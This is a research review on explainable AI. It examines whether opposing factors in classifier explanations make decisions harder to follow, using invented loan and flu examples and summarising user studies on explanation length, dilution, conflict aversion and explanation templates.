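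*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The 104 participants chose between a full explanation and a contrastive one, which covers only why the agent did one thing instead of another. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in the other two. The results did not support the prediction that people would rate the contrastive versions as higher in quality.

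A longer explanation need not feel harder to understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people saw charts from seven scenarios, with and without a six-part written explanation. Average perceived understanding was higher with the written explanation in all seven scenarios, even though it gave people much more to read. The study doesn't show whether charts with divided evidence are harder to understand, because the scenarios also differed in subject and type of chart.

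An explanation that gives only one reason can also make people suspicious. *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (2020) asked participants why they trusted or distrusted a system's answers. The second most common reason for distrust, given by 7% of participants, was that the system had considered only one factor. Ten of the 35 people who had noticed flaws in the system's reasoning mentioned this one. The system answered questions rather than classifying cases, but a loan officer might well react the same way to an approval that rests almost entirely on credit history.

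One more result points away from the hypothesis. Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, compared three kinds of chart for an automated fact-checker, all designed to give the same output. The LIME and SHAP charts showed whether each feature counted for or against, while the third used a single shade. People agreed with the fact-checker less often when they saw the single-shade chart. Lim and Perrault suggest that showing both directions had more visual impact and was therefore more convincing.

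People who could see which way each factor pointed agreed more. They may not have weighed the opposing factors, though, since two colours may look more thorough than one. Of all the explanations in the experiment, only SHAP produced significantly more agreement than no explanation. The comparison was also between ways of showing the evidence, not between one-sided and divided evidence.

### Separating opposition from nearness and length

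The studies differ in what they varied, and none of them varied opposition by itself:

| Study | Nearness to the threshold | Opposition | Length or number of factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Varied, as the model's certainty | Varied roughly, through the type of explanation | Similar for both types of explanation |
| Jalali and colleagues, first part | Varied, with one case of each kind | Not measured | Five features in every case |
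| Zhang and colleagues | Varied in five bands | Not controlled; the two sides balanced near 50% | Eight attributes in every case |
| *Explainable agency* | Not varied | Not varied | Varied, as the amount of detail |
| *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* | Not varied | Not varied | Varied, as contrastive or full |
| *Can AI Help Explain AI?* | Not varied | Not varied | Varied, by adding text |
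| Lim and Perrault | Not varied | Same evidence, with or without its direction | Charts designed to give the same output |

The bank's applicants A and B have the same score and the same number of factors, but they differ in two ways besides how divided their evidence is. B has several large factors where A has one, so people might struggle with B even if all its factors pointed the same way. B's bars are also longer in total, which is unavoidable because, with the net evidence fixed, Opoku and Banahene's conflict score can rise only if the mass rises too.

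Two more invented applicants would help separate these explanations. The baseline is again 0.8, and the conflict scores cover only the factors.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant P | Applicant Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | +2.0, +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 | +2.4, +1.7, −1.2, −0.7 | +0.6, +0.6, +0.5, +0.5 | +5.0, +0.5, +0.3, −0.2 |
| Evidence mass | 2.4 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Conflict score | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.07 |
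| Chance of repayment | 95% | 95% | 95% | 99.8% |

With only A and B, a researcher could find a real difference without knowing its cause. P has four factors of similar size and no opposition. If people find P as hard to follow as B, the difficulty probably comes from having to combine several factors. Q has the same mass as B and almost no opposition, but its score is much higher. If people understand A, P and Q about equally well, and B less well, opposition is the most likely cause.

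Jalali and colleagues found that SHAP's charts showed long bars even when every contribution was small, which misled participants who did not check the scale. If each chart stretches its longest bar to the full width, A's and Q's longest bars will look the same, although one contribution is two and a half times the other. A study of this kind therefore needs a fixed scale, or participants won't see the difference in mass that Q is meant to test.

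Some explanation methods can hide opposing evidence altogether. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network in which one input pushes the total up by 0.9, the other pushes it down by 1, and the output is zero. Methods that rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in the inputs, give both inputs a contribution of zero. The method proposed in the paper gives them +0.9 and −0.9. A user would see no evidence in the first display and strong opposing evidence in the second, so a study that used only the first and found no effect would not show how people handle divided evidence.

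The procedure would also have to differ from those of the existing studies. Participants would need to see an explanation of the case they answer questions about, unlike in the first part of Jalali and colleagues' study. They would have to rate their trust after each case, not once at the end as in Warren and colleagues' experiment. They would also need to see many cases of each kind, in random order, with the model right equally often for each kind, so that one unusual applicant or a run of bad advice could not decide the result.

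## Why might opposing factors make a decision harder to follow?

Psychologists have described several effects that could make applicant B's loan decision harder to follow than applicant A's. People prefer explanations with few causes, and combining many amounts takes effort. Irrelevant information can weaken the impression that relevant information makes. People also distrust sources that disagree, and an unanswered objection may put them off.

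Only two of these effects, distrust of disagreeing sources and unanswered objections, depend on factors opposing each other. The preference for few causes depends on the number of factors, whichever way they point, and dilution probably does too. Effort could increase because the list is long or because its factors conflict. None of these effects requires a score near the threshold, though people's dislike of conflict is easy to mistake for a dislike of uncertainty. Most of the original experiments did not involve classifiers, so deriving a prediction about the bank's applicants from them takes some work.

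### A preference for fewer causes

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to imagine being a doctor on an alien planet. A patient has two symptoms. One disease causes both symptoms, while two other diseases each cause one of them. When the students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

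Choosing the single disease may just be good reasoning, because having two diseases is usually less likely than having one. So Lombrozo told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, 610 had one of the other two diseases, and 620 had the other. If the diseases are independent, an alien has about a 67% chance of having both common diseases, ten times its chance of having the rare one. Over a third of the students who saw these figures still chose the single disease.

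Across all eight versions, 71% of the students chose the simple explanation, a single disease, over the complex one, two diseases. They behaved as if the simple explanation had started out about four times as likely as the complex one, and then adjusted for the numbers roughly correctly. Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain this preference, since 69% could solve a problem of this kind when asked directly, and those students were only slightly more likely to choose the two diseases.

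If the same preference affects explanations of classifiers, people should be more satisfied with one large factor than with several, even when they all support the same decision. People should then find the explanation for applicant P, who has four similar factors in favour of approval, about as unsatisfying as B's. If they liked P's explanation as much as A's, the preference would not explain any trouble they had with B's.

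The preference for simple explanations may be weaker here. Lombrozo's students were choosing between rival explanations without knowing which was true, while the bank's explanation lists what the model used. In a later experiment, Lombrozo found that people could overcome the preference when the probabilities clearly supported the complex explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference also depends on causal structure. It was strongest when people had to explain two independent effects, like the alien's symptoms, and modest when two causes jointly produced one effect. A third structure reversed it. A loan approval is one effect with several joint causes, so a modest preference seems the best guess. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal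 explanation*, add that complex explanations often account for the data better, which gives people a reason to want them.

Studies of explained classifiers mostly find that people want more than one factor. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) describes studies in which people compared an explanation with three features to one with six. In one study, 216 people judged explanations of online adverts and refused loans. In another, 960 people judged explanations of approved or refused bank loans for a laptop or a house. People preferred six features to three in five of the six conditions. In the remaining condition, a refused laptop loan, the difference was not significant. For the refused loans in the smaller study, the estimates imply that a person with average preferences would choose six features over three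 about 72% of the time, if the explanations were otherwise alike.

The participants guessed what a fictional customer would prefer, which may differ from their own preferences. There were also only six features, and Ramon and colleagues did not test comprehension.

Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, got a similar result in early 2024 with 280 people and a credit-risk model. Participants rated explanations with two or three features as understandable in over 80% of answers, compared with under 75% for explanations with only one. Two features did slightly better than three. These percentages may be somewhat off, because the paper also reports only about 75% for the best combinations of explanation type and number of features. People were also more likely to find the detail sufficient with more features, from about 35% with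 one to 60% with three.

Plain lists of reasons became more understandable with each added feature, but a more complicated type of explanation became less understandable as it grew. This type used an "even if" clause to describe changes to the applicant that would leave the prediction the same. Such changes are not quite opposing evidence, but the result suggests that how the factors relate to each other matters more than how many there are. If people struggle with B, whose explanation has only four factors, a preference for few causes is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

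### The effort of combining amounts

People may want an explanation to include several factors and still find it hard to combine them. To see why the bank approved B, a reader has to add 2.4 and 1.7, subtract 1.2 and 0.7, and compare the result with what the bank required. With P, the reader can see at once that everything in the application favours approval.

Most of the evidence on how much effort explanations take is about their length. Narayanan and colleagues (2018) had people check whether a system's output followed from its stated reasons, and longer explanations generally took longer to check. Liedeker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which people answered less accurately and less confidently when the representation of a model was larger.

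*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested two ways of shortening an explanation. Its 99 participants (the group sizes add up to only 97) learned rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti, such as which cacti grow slowly. For each kind of plant, they studied two examples with explanations and then classified six new ones without explanations. One group got full explanations. A second got explanations that clustered details with the same consequence, so that a flower's habitat became "water or mud". A third got explanations that left out details that didn't affect the classification, and a fourth got explanations with both changes.

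Clustering made people significantly more accurate than the full explanation did, with or without the removal of irrelevant details. Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. People who got both changes answered significantly faster than those who got full explanations and those who got clustering alone. Saribatur and colleagues therefore attribute the gain in speed to removal, although the group that got only removal had just 15 people and was not significantly faster than the group with full explanations.

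None of this required weighing features against each other. A cactus grew slowly only if it met every condition in the rule, so no strong feature could make up for a weak one. The details that Saribatur and colleagues removed were also strictly irrelevant, because the classifications were the same without them. B's large loan, however, lowered the score by 1.2, so leaving it out would make the explanation easier to read but misrepresent the decision.

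The evidence that opposing factors in particular make a decision harder to follow is mostly indirect. Shubatt and Yang's work on tradeoffs concerns people who have to make a choice themselves rather than follow a classifier's. Some practitioners in Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' interviews misread minus signs, but they misunderstood what a number meant rather than failing to add the numbers together.

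If subtraction is the problem, people should take longer to read B than a list with the same number of bars, of the same lengths, all pointing one way. They should also make more mistakes with B on questions that depend on the total, such as whether the bank would still approve the loan if the income were average. Showing the sum of each side should remove much of the difference. Equal times and equal accuracy would be evidence against subtraction being the problem, as long as participants had some reason to work out the total.

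Many users will have no reason to weigh the opposing factors, because the classifier has already done so for them. Zhang and colleagues' participants did not become more reluctant to follow the model when its coloured bars nearly balanced, as we would expect if they never weighed the bars. Effort may also be hard to detect with questionnaires. Saribatur and colleagues found differences in accuracy and speed, but no significant difference in participants' confidence or in how useful they found the explanations.

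### Dilution by weak or irrelevant items

In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect. People who knew something informative about a person made less extreme predictions when they also learned irrelevant details. For example, a loan applicant's record of always repaying loans might seem less impressive to someone who also learns the applicant's favourite sport.

An experiment by Shanteau (1975) measured the effect. One box contained 70% white beads and 30% red, and another contained the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each one back. After every two beads, participants estimated the probability that the box was the mostly white one.

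The table compares their average estimates with the correct probability, assuming the two boxes were equally likely at the start. Each white bead has a weight of evidence of +0.85 (the natural log of 7/3) and each red bead −0.85, so we can also calculate Opoku and Banahene's measures.

| | After 2 beads | After 4 beads | After 6 beads |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and red beads | 2 and 0 | 3 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
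| Average estimate | 69.3% | 64.0% | 60.6% |
| Correct probability | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Net evidence | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Evidence mass | 1.69 | 3.39 | 5.08 |
| Conflict score | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

A white bead and a red bead are each informative alone, but together they cancel out. Psychologists treat each added pair as uninformative because it leaves the correct answer unchanged. Shanteau's participants therefore saw the evidence become more and more divided while the net evidence stayed the same, and their estimates fell by almost nine percentage points. Of the older experiments, this one comes closest to comparing A with B.

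However, the number of beads tripled at the same time. People may average pieces of evidence when they should add them. If so, a longer list with the same total will always look weaker. Averaging predicts no difference between A and B, because both have four factors whose contributions total 2.2, an average of 0.55. Alternatively, people may go by the share of the evidence on each side. By weight, 96% of A's evidence favours approval, compared with 68% of B's, so B should look weaker. With beads of equal weight, the average and the share always fall together, so we cannot tell from Shanteau's results which one people use.

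Adding the same proportion of blue beads to both boxes would be a simple way to help test whether length or opposition causes the effect, since each blue bead would be uninformative individually. If drawing two blue beads lowered the estimates as much as drawing a white and a red one, length would be enough to explain the effect. If only the white and red pair lowered them, opposition would be the more likely cause.

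Averaging could even work against the hypothesis that people have more trouble with divided evidence. A's explanation lists three tiny contributions beside the large one, and two of the three favour approval. Someone who averages would be more impressed by A's credit history alone than by the full list. An explanation with one dominant factor and several small ones might then seem weaker than a short explanation with evidence on both sides.

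Dilution also depends on which details are added. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart suggest from two experiments that uninformative details matter because they change how well a person seems to fit a category. Typical details can remove or reverse the effect. If this holds for loans, a detail with no weight in the model might make the case for approval seem stronger if it seems typical of a reliable borrower, and weaker if it doesn't.

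People may also assume that an explanation mentions only factors that matter. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that this assumption, which is normal in conversation, partly causes dilution. In its experiment, positive or negative information about a product had less influence on people's judgments when it came with uninformative details. An explainer, however, may list every factor in the data, however small its contribution. If the assumption causes dilution, then telling users that the list is automatic and includes factors that barely mattered should reduce it. If this warning made no difference, that would be evidence against the conversational account, but not against averaging.

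Shanteau's participants had to work out the probability themselves, whereas the bank's staff can see that A and B have the same score of 3.0 (the baseline of 0.8 plus contributions of 2.2), which means a 95% chance of repayment. Dilution might still make B's approval feel less justified, but it should have less influence on what people think the model predicts.

### Disagreement between sources

People respond differently to vague information and to conflicting information, even when both leave them about equally uncertain. In three studies, Smithson (1999, *Conflict aversion*) found that people generally preferred two vague sources that agreed to two equally believable sources that conflicted. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible.

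In the first experiment of *Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025), 100 participants read what two bloggers thought about a new medicine, a gamble, a stock and a pair of headphones. In one group, for example, both bloggers claimed that the medicine helped between 30% and 70% of patients. In the other, one blogger put the figure at 30% and the other at 70%. Participants who read conflicting figures rated the bloggers as less credible and had weaker preferences for the options. In another experiment, neutralising the loss of credibility reduced the effect on preferences, so distrust of the sources probably causes at least part of that effect.

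Both groups saw the same range of possible values, so a simple dislike of not knowing can't explain the difference. In *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, 30 participants were on average averse to conflict but attracted to ambiguity. On an index where 1 is neutral and higher numbers mean more aversion, they averaged 1.69 for conflict and 0.85 for ambiguity. The two attitudes were not significantly correlated (r = .29), though a moderate correlation could easily go undetected in a sample of 30.

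Cases C and D, invented earlier to illustrate the conflict score, could help test this with a classifier. Both have a probability of 52.5%, but C has almost no evidence, while D has strong evidence on both sides. Conflict aversion predicts that users will trust the explanation of D less. If they trust both explanations equally, any loss of trust compared with a clear decision is probably due to uncertainty.

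However, the factors in an explanation probably do not count as conflicting sources. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (Smithson, 2015) defines conflict as disagreement among sources about some aspect of reality. If one blogger claims that a medicine helps 30% of patients and another claims 70%, at least one must be wrong, which is a good reason to doubt them. B's clean credit history and large loan are compatible facts about the applicant, so accepting one gives no reason to doubt the other.

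The effect is more likely when the factors are reports, such as the opinions of two doctors or the documents in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. Yet in that experiment, explanations that described conflicts with the documents did not significantly reduce trust in the system. A more direct test would show two groups the same +2.0 and −1.9, telling one group that the numbers are ratings from two credit agencies and the other that they are the effects of income and loan size. If trust fell only in the first group, the problem would be disagreement between sources, not opposing factors in general.

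The effect might also depend on whether users can compare explanations. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2025) found that people treated conflicting and ambiguous information alike when choosing between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. People overwhelmingly avoided conflict only when they had to choose between a conflicting lottery and an ambiguous one that was otherwise identical. This suggests that an applicant who sees a single explanation may not mind the conflict in it, while a loan officer who reads dozens a day might. Comparison isn't always necessary, though, because Zhu and colleagues found their difference between two separate groups.

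Whether the outcome is good or bad also matters. Smithson found marked conflict aversion when the outcome was positive, but people were almost evenly split when it was negative. When a bad outcome was very likely, they even preferred conflict, perhaps because disagreement gave them some hope. Their ratings of the sources' credibility did not change in this way. An applicant refused by the bank might therefore welcome some evidence in favour of approval without trusting the explanation more.

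### Counter-evidence without an answer

Research on persuasion distinguishes one-sided messages, which give only the arguments for a position, from two-sided messages, which also bring up arguments against it. O'Keefe's 1999 review of the experiments found that two-sided messages persuade better than one-sided ones if they refute the opposing arguments, but worse if they only mention them.

Explanations of classifier decisions usually mention opposing factors without answering them. B's explanation, for example, gives the size of the loan and the short time in the job as reasons against approval but doesn't answer either. If O'Keefe's result carries over, staff should accept B's approval least often when the explanation only mentions these two factors, more often when it omits them, and most often when it answers them. If all three versions had the same effect, unanswered counter-evidence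 would not be the problem. This prediction is about reliance and applies whether the model is right or wrong.

It is not clear what an honest answer would look like. The size of the loan lowered the score by 1.2 and income raised it by 1.7, so income outweighed the concern about the loan without removing it. If the bank wrote that the loan is large but the applicant's high income easily covers the repayments, it would seem to refute the concern, which the list of contributions does not support. It would be more accurate to write that the high income counted for more than the size of the loan. It is an open question whether readers would take that as an answer or as another bare mention.

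Participants in Warren and colleagues' study used slightly fewer verdicts when the explanation covered both sides. The difference was in the direction O'Keefe's result predicts, but it was not significant.

Ramon and colleagues also compared one-sided and two-sided lists of factors. For adverts, people clearly preferred one-sided lists. By the study's estimates, someone with average preferences would choose them about 75% of the time. Perhaps someone who wonders why an advert appeared cares little about why it might not have. For loans, the study found no significant difference in any condition. The estimates for approved loans leaned towards two-sided lists, especially for laptops, where two-sided lists scored 0.87 and one-sided lists 0.04 on the study's preference scale.

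These comparisons are indirect because participants never saw a one-sided and a two-sided list together. Each pair contained one list and one counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the decision. The study also measured preference, and a loan officer might like an explanation that includes drawbacks but be less convinced by the decision. Still, if unanswered counter-evidence generally put people off, some sign of this should have appeared for approved loans, where counter-evidence casts doubt on good news. Studies of two-sided displays in AI systems are a more direct test, since they can also measure whether people follow the advice.

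### Differences between users and decisions

People can find an explanation tiring to read and still trust it. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, randomly assigned 698 people to one of six scenarios involving loans, medical diagnoses, driving or film recommendations. Each person ranked six explanations of the same decision. One, the complete explanation, listed all the causes. Most of the others gave only a few, and most made a comparison, for instance with another person or the user's own earlier situation.

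Participants ranked the complete explanation first overall for understandability, sufficiency, usefulness, trust and general preference, but below four of the others for how easily they could tell important from unimportant information. This is some evidence that extra effort does not necessarily lower trust. However, Ahn and Alikhani did not vary whether the causes opposed each other. They also measured only perceived understanding, so participants may have understood a different explanation better.

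The refused loan was an exception, because people in that scenario liked the complete explanation less than people in the others did. They most liked an explanation of what would have led to approval and a comparison with someone whose application had succeeded. A person who has just been refused a loan presumably wants to know what to change. Ramon and colleagues similarly found that people disliked counterfactual explanations of approved loans but not of refused ones. A study of opposing evidence that used only refusals, or only approvals, might therefore reach a conclusion that does not hold for the other.

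Personal traits seem to matter less consistently. In Ahn and Alikhani's data, people with more education were more likely to find the complete explanation understandable. Ramon and colleagues used a short test of whether participants reflect before answering, with questions whose first answer to come to mind is wrong. Participants who scored higher had a stronger preference for specific details about loans, such as exact features instead of broad categories, but were not more likely to prefer six features over three.

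Users' existing beliefs about the decision are a further complication. In written comments, 135 of Ahn and Alikhani's participants said they liked or disliked an explanation because of a particular feature in it. Many in the loan scenario thought income or employment was what mattered, and some objected to any use of age, gender or marital status. Time in the job counted 0.7 against B but only 0.1 against A, so a user who thinks it should not count at all might object more to B's explanation for reasons unrelated to the opposing factors. Researchers could check for this by asking participants, before they see any explanations, how much each factor should count.

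## How do explanation categories present opposing factors?

Systems that explain a decision in words usually sort its factors into categories. A loan officer might read that applicant B's credit history was "typical evidence" for approval and the size of the loan was "counter-evidence", instead of seeing that the first raised the score by 2.4 and the second lowered it by 1.2. A category can also describe a whole case, such as one with divided evidence. Someone has to choose the cut-offs for both kinds of category, and that choice determines how much of the opposing evidence users see.

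In user studies, people mostly rate explanations that acknowledge opposing factors above shorter ones that don't. But these ratings are opinions about the explanations, and no study seems to have tested the categories separately from the text around them.

### Biran and McKeown's roles

In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) present a method to help people without machine-learning expertise judge whether a prediction is right. The method gives each factor a role, then turns the roles into sentences. It works on linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the factors. For other classifiers, they suggest first fitting a linear approximation, as LIME does.

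The method starts with two numbers for each factor:

effect = coefficient × the factor's value in this case

importance = coefficient × the factor's average value in training cases of the predicted class

A factor's effect is its contribution, and its importance is the contribution we would expect in a typical case of that class. Comparing the two shows whether the factor contributed as it usually does.

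Suppose case B is a patient whom a classifier diagnoses with flu. The four factors and their contributions are a high fever (+2.4), muscle aches (+0.9), a flu vaccination (−1.6) and falling ill outside the flu season (−0.5). Each factor is either present (1) or absent (0), and this patient has all four. The importance of each factor is then its coefficient times the share of flu patients who have it. The shares here are invented.

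| | High fever | Muscle aches | Vaccination | Out of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | +2.4 | +0.9 | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Share of flu patients | 90% | 70% | 30% | 20% |
| Importance | +2.16 | +0.63 | −0.48 | −0.10 |

The next step classifies factors as high or low importance, treating positive and negative factors separately. On each side, the method finds the smallest set of factors that together have more than 75% of the total importance, and classifies those as high and the rest as low. The cut-off is halfway between the least important factor in the set and the most important one outside it.

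Fever has 77% of the positive importance, so it is the only positive factor classed as high, and the positive cut-off is about 1.40. Vaccination has 83% of the negative importance, which puts the negative cut-off at 0.29. By the same cut-offs, fever has a high positive effect, muscle aches have a low one, and both negative effects are high.

Each combination of importance and effect has a role:

| | High positive effect | Low effect | High negative effect |
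|---|---|---|---|
| High positive importance | Normal evidence | Missing evidence | Contrarian counter-evidence |
| Low importance | Exceptional evidence | Negligible | Exceptional counter-evidence |
| High negative importance | Contrarian evidence | Missing counter-evidence | Normal counter-evidence |

Missing evidence is a useful category because an ordinary list of contributions can hide it. If a patient had no fever, fever would contribute zero, but the explanation would still mention its absence because most flu patients have a fever. The two contrarian roles describe factors that push in the opposite direction from usual. They cannot occur in this example because they require factors that can have negative values.

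Users can draw different conclusions from evidence in the same role. Biran and McKeown point out that missing evidence may mean the prediction is wrong, or that the other evidence is unusually good. They include counter-evidence because users may see it as a reason to distrust the prediction, even though the model gave more weight to the evidence supporting it.

The method drops negligible factors and has five interchangeable templates for each of the other eight roles. One template for normal evidence reads "exhibits typical evidence in support of the prediction". Further sentences explain why a factor matters in the real world, and connectives such as "however" can show where the evidence changes direction. With similar wording for the other roles, the explanation of case B might be:

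> The model predicts flu. The high fever is typical evidence for the prediction, but the vaccination is typical evidence against it, and the time of year is unusual evidence against it.

This explanation reads as one reason for the diagnosis and two against. It leaves out muscle aches, which contributed +0.9, but includes the time of year, which contributed only −0.5. The three factors it mentions have a conflict score of 0.93, compared with 0.78 for all four, so the explanation makes the evidence look more divided than it was. This happens because the cut-off is lower on the negative side. A lower negative cut-off is probably common, because cases in a class usually have less evidence against the class than for it.

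The wording also depends on other patients. If 81% of flu patients had muscle aches instead of 70%, fever's share of the positive importance would fall just below 75%. Muscle aches would then count as normal evidence, and the explanation would mention them, even though nothing about this patient had changed. The word "typical" may also mislead, since only 30% of flu patients in the example are vaccinated.

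### The stock-prediction experiment

Biran and McKeown tested their approach on a model that made stock predictions. 33 annotators gave 1,948 answers across four conditions. Average satisfaction rose from 2.54 to 3.38 with the new justifications, while agreement with the predictions fell from 85.2% to 81.3%. Biran and McKeown conclude that the approach significantly helps people decide whether predictions are accurate.

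However, the accuracy figures are oddly low, at 24% to 32%, when random guessing between two answers would give about 50%. If people agreed with 85.2% of the predictions and were right only 24% of the time, at most 39% of the predictions can have been correct. The experiment may have used mostly wrong predictions, or "accuracy" may not simply be the share of right answers. Until that is clear, the satisfaction result is easier to interpret than the accuracy result.

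No condition isolated counter-evidence. The higher satisfaction could have come from the roles, the background information about each factor, or just having more to read, so the experiment did not test the categories themselves.

### Simpler categories

Later systems often use simpler schemes. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, criticize most text explanations for still being static lists of important features, which show what influenced a prediction but not why it occurred.

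The template in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) groups SHAP contributions only by sign. It states the prediction, then lists the supporting factors by rank as the justification and any opposing factors as a caveat. This avoids different cut-offs for supporting and opposing factors, but the caveat can include a factor that barely mattered beside one that nearly changed the decision.

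Other schemes describe the strength of evidence in words. The tutorial by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues calls a weight of evidence between 2.3 and 4.61 "strong" and anything higher "decisive". These cut-offs correspond to multiplying the odds by 10 and by 100. If the bank used them, applicant B's credit history (+2.4) would be strong evidence but applicant A's (+2.0) would not, even though A's approval rests almost entirely on it. Because these words describe absolute strength, they do not tell users which factor dominates.

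*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a version with seven categories, from decisive evidence against to decisive evidence in favour. It recommends keeping a factor's importance separate from its weight and having a domain expert decide the importance. A doctor might then mark vaccination as important regardless of the training data.

Words for weak evidence are the most likely to mislead. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes the weak evidence effect, in which weak evidence for an outcome makes people think it less likely. It also describes a study of how jurors interpret evidence, in which verbal expressions of low strength caused a lot of miscommunication and numbers worked best. If the same is true of classifier explanations, saying that muscle aches "slightly support" a flu diagnosis could make readers think flu less likely. This is a reason to leave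 weak factors out or give their numbers.

### Predictions that clash with expectations

A factor can also oppose a decision by making people expect a different one. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2021) wrote explanations for this situation in *Explaining Decision-Tree Predictions by Addressing Potential Conflicts between Predictions and Plausible Expectations*. Their classifiers were decision trees, which reach an outcome by following a path of questions about the case. A tree has no signed contributions, so they identified these conflicts using probabilities from the training data.

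In one example, a childcare centre's model gives priority admission to a child who already has good childcare. The prediction looks surprising because 54% of such children go on the waiting list and only 11% get priority. But nearly all of them get priority when the parents' employment is challenging and the child's health is average. The explanation gives the expectation first, then "however", then the combination of factors that overrides it.

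This is a two-sided message that answers the objection. Answering honestly is easier here than for applicant B's large loan, because good childcare counts against priority only when considered alone.

Maruf and colleagues distinguished four kinds of clash between what people expect and what the classifier does. In the first, the predicted outcome looks unlikely. In the second, another outcome looks more likely. In the third, the outcome is as expected, but a factor that people would expect to matter had no effect. In the fourth, another outcome looks more likely because of a factor that had no effect.

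In the experiment, 41 people imagined running a childcare centre, and 42 others imagined working for a telecoms company whose model predicted which customers would leave. For each case, they saw the relevant probabilities, guessed the model's prediction, and then saw the actual prediction with two explanations side by side. The basic explanation only described the path through the tree, while the other also addressed the clash. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5, and lower is better in the fourth row.

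| | Childcare, clash addressed | Childcare, basic | Telecoms, clash addressed | Telecoms, basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.43 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 2.93 |
| Helps to understand the AI's reasoning | 3.61 | 3.02 | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| Makes user willing to act | 3.56 | 3.23 | 3.16 | 3.09 |
| Misleading, contradictory or irrelevant content | 2.72 | 2.55 | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| Times preferred | 112 | 45 | 117 | 78 |

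All the differences for childcare were significant. For telecoms, only the differences in completeness and preference were.

Addressing the conflict between factors helped most when the prediction surprised people. In the childcare group, participants who had guessed differently from the model rated the basic explanation 2.66 for understanding, while those who had guessed the same rated it 3.20. Both rated the longer explanation 3.61. People did not clearly prefer the longer explanation when the only surprise was that a factor had no effect.

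The longer explanations averaged 60 words and the basic ones 29, so length could account for some of the difference, though probably not all of it, because people did not prefer every kind of longer explanation. The study measured perceived understanding but not actual comprehension. It also left out cases without a clash, so it cannot show whether clashes make decisions harder to follow.

A journal version, *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023), adds a second experiment, in which 89 people imagined being patients with a predicted risk of heart disease and chose follow-up questions. One of the six questions asked why the model had not made the opposite prediction. The answer might be that about 60% of otherwise similar men were at low risk, but the patient's high total cholesterol put him at high risk.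 This question ranked third when the goal was to understand the prediction, fourth when it was to change the prediction, and last when it was to keep it. People's interest in the evidence for another outcome therefore seems to depend on their goal, although each goal came with a different patient, which may also have affected their choices.

### Conceding the main objection

*Generating Simple, Conservative and Unifying Explanations for Logistic Regression Models* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to the bank's situation, because features in logistic regression make signed contributions to the prediction. The model in the study classified cars as acceptable or unacceptable to a dealership. Forty participants each saw four cars, with three explanations of each prediction side by side.

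The simple explanation gave only the main reasons, such as a seating capacity of four and a medium safety rating. The conservative explanation began by conceding an opposing factor (for one car, "Even though this car has a high buying price"), then gave the same reasons and a change that would reverse the decision. The unifying explanation gave the main reasons and the proportion of cars with the same features that the model accepted, which was 85 out of 100 for that car.

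These were the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

| | Simple | Conservative | Unifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.71 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| Helps to understand the AI's reasoning | 4.43 | 5.64 | 5.58 |
| Makes user want to act | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.59 |
| Liked | 3.40 | 5.21 | 5.18 |

The conservative and unifying explanations both did significantly better than the simple one on all four measures, and they did not differ significantly from each other. People did not find the conservative explanation significantly more misleading, contradictory or irrelevant than the others.

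Mentioning an opposing factor did not put people off. But the unifying explanation did just as well without any, which suggests that people mainly wanted more information than the simple explanation gave. The concession also always came with a possible change, so we cannot tell how people would have rated it alone. Like the earlier studies, this one had no comprehension test.

The simple explanation uses the smallest set of supporting factors that outweighs everything on the other side, so it can leave out opposing evidence that is almost as strong as the reasons it gives. For the car above, seating and safety contribute 1.48 + 0.94 = 2.42. The buying price (−0.45), the maintenance cost (−0.29) and the model's starting value (−1.67) total 2.41 against them. If the safety rating had contributed 0.02 less, the explanation would have needed a third reason.

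The concession covers the largest opposing factor and any others at least 75% as large. Maintenance cost falls just short of this threshold, so the buying price is the only opposing factor users read about. They never learn about the starting value, which opposes acceptance more than both costs combined. The conflict score is 0.39 for the factors alone and 0.88 with the starting value included.

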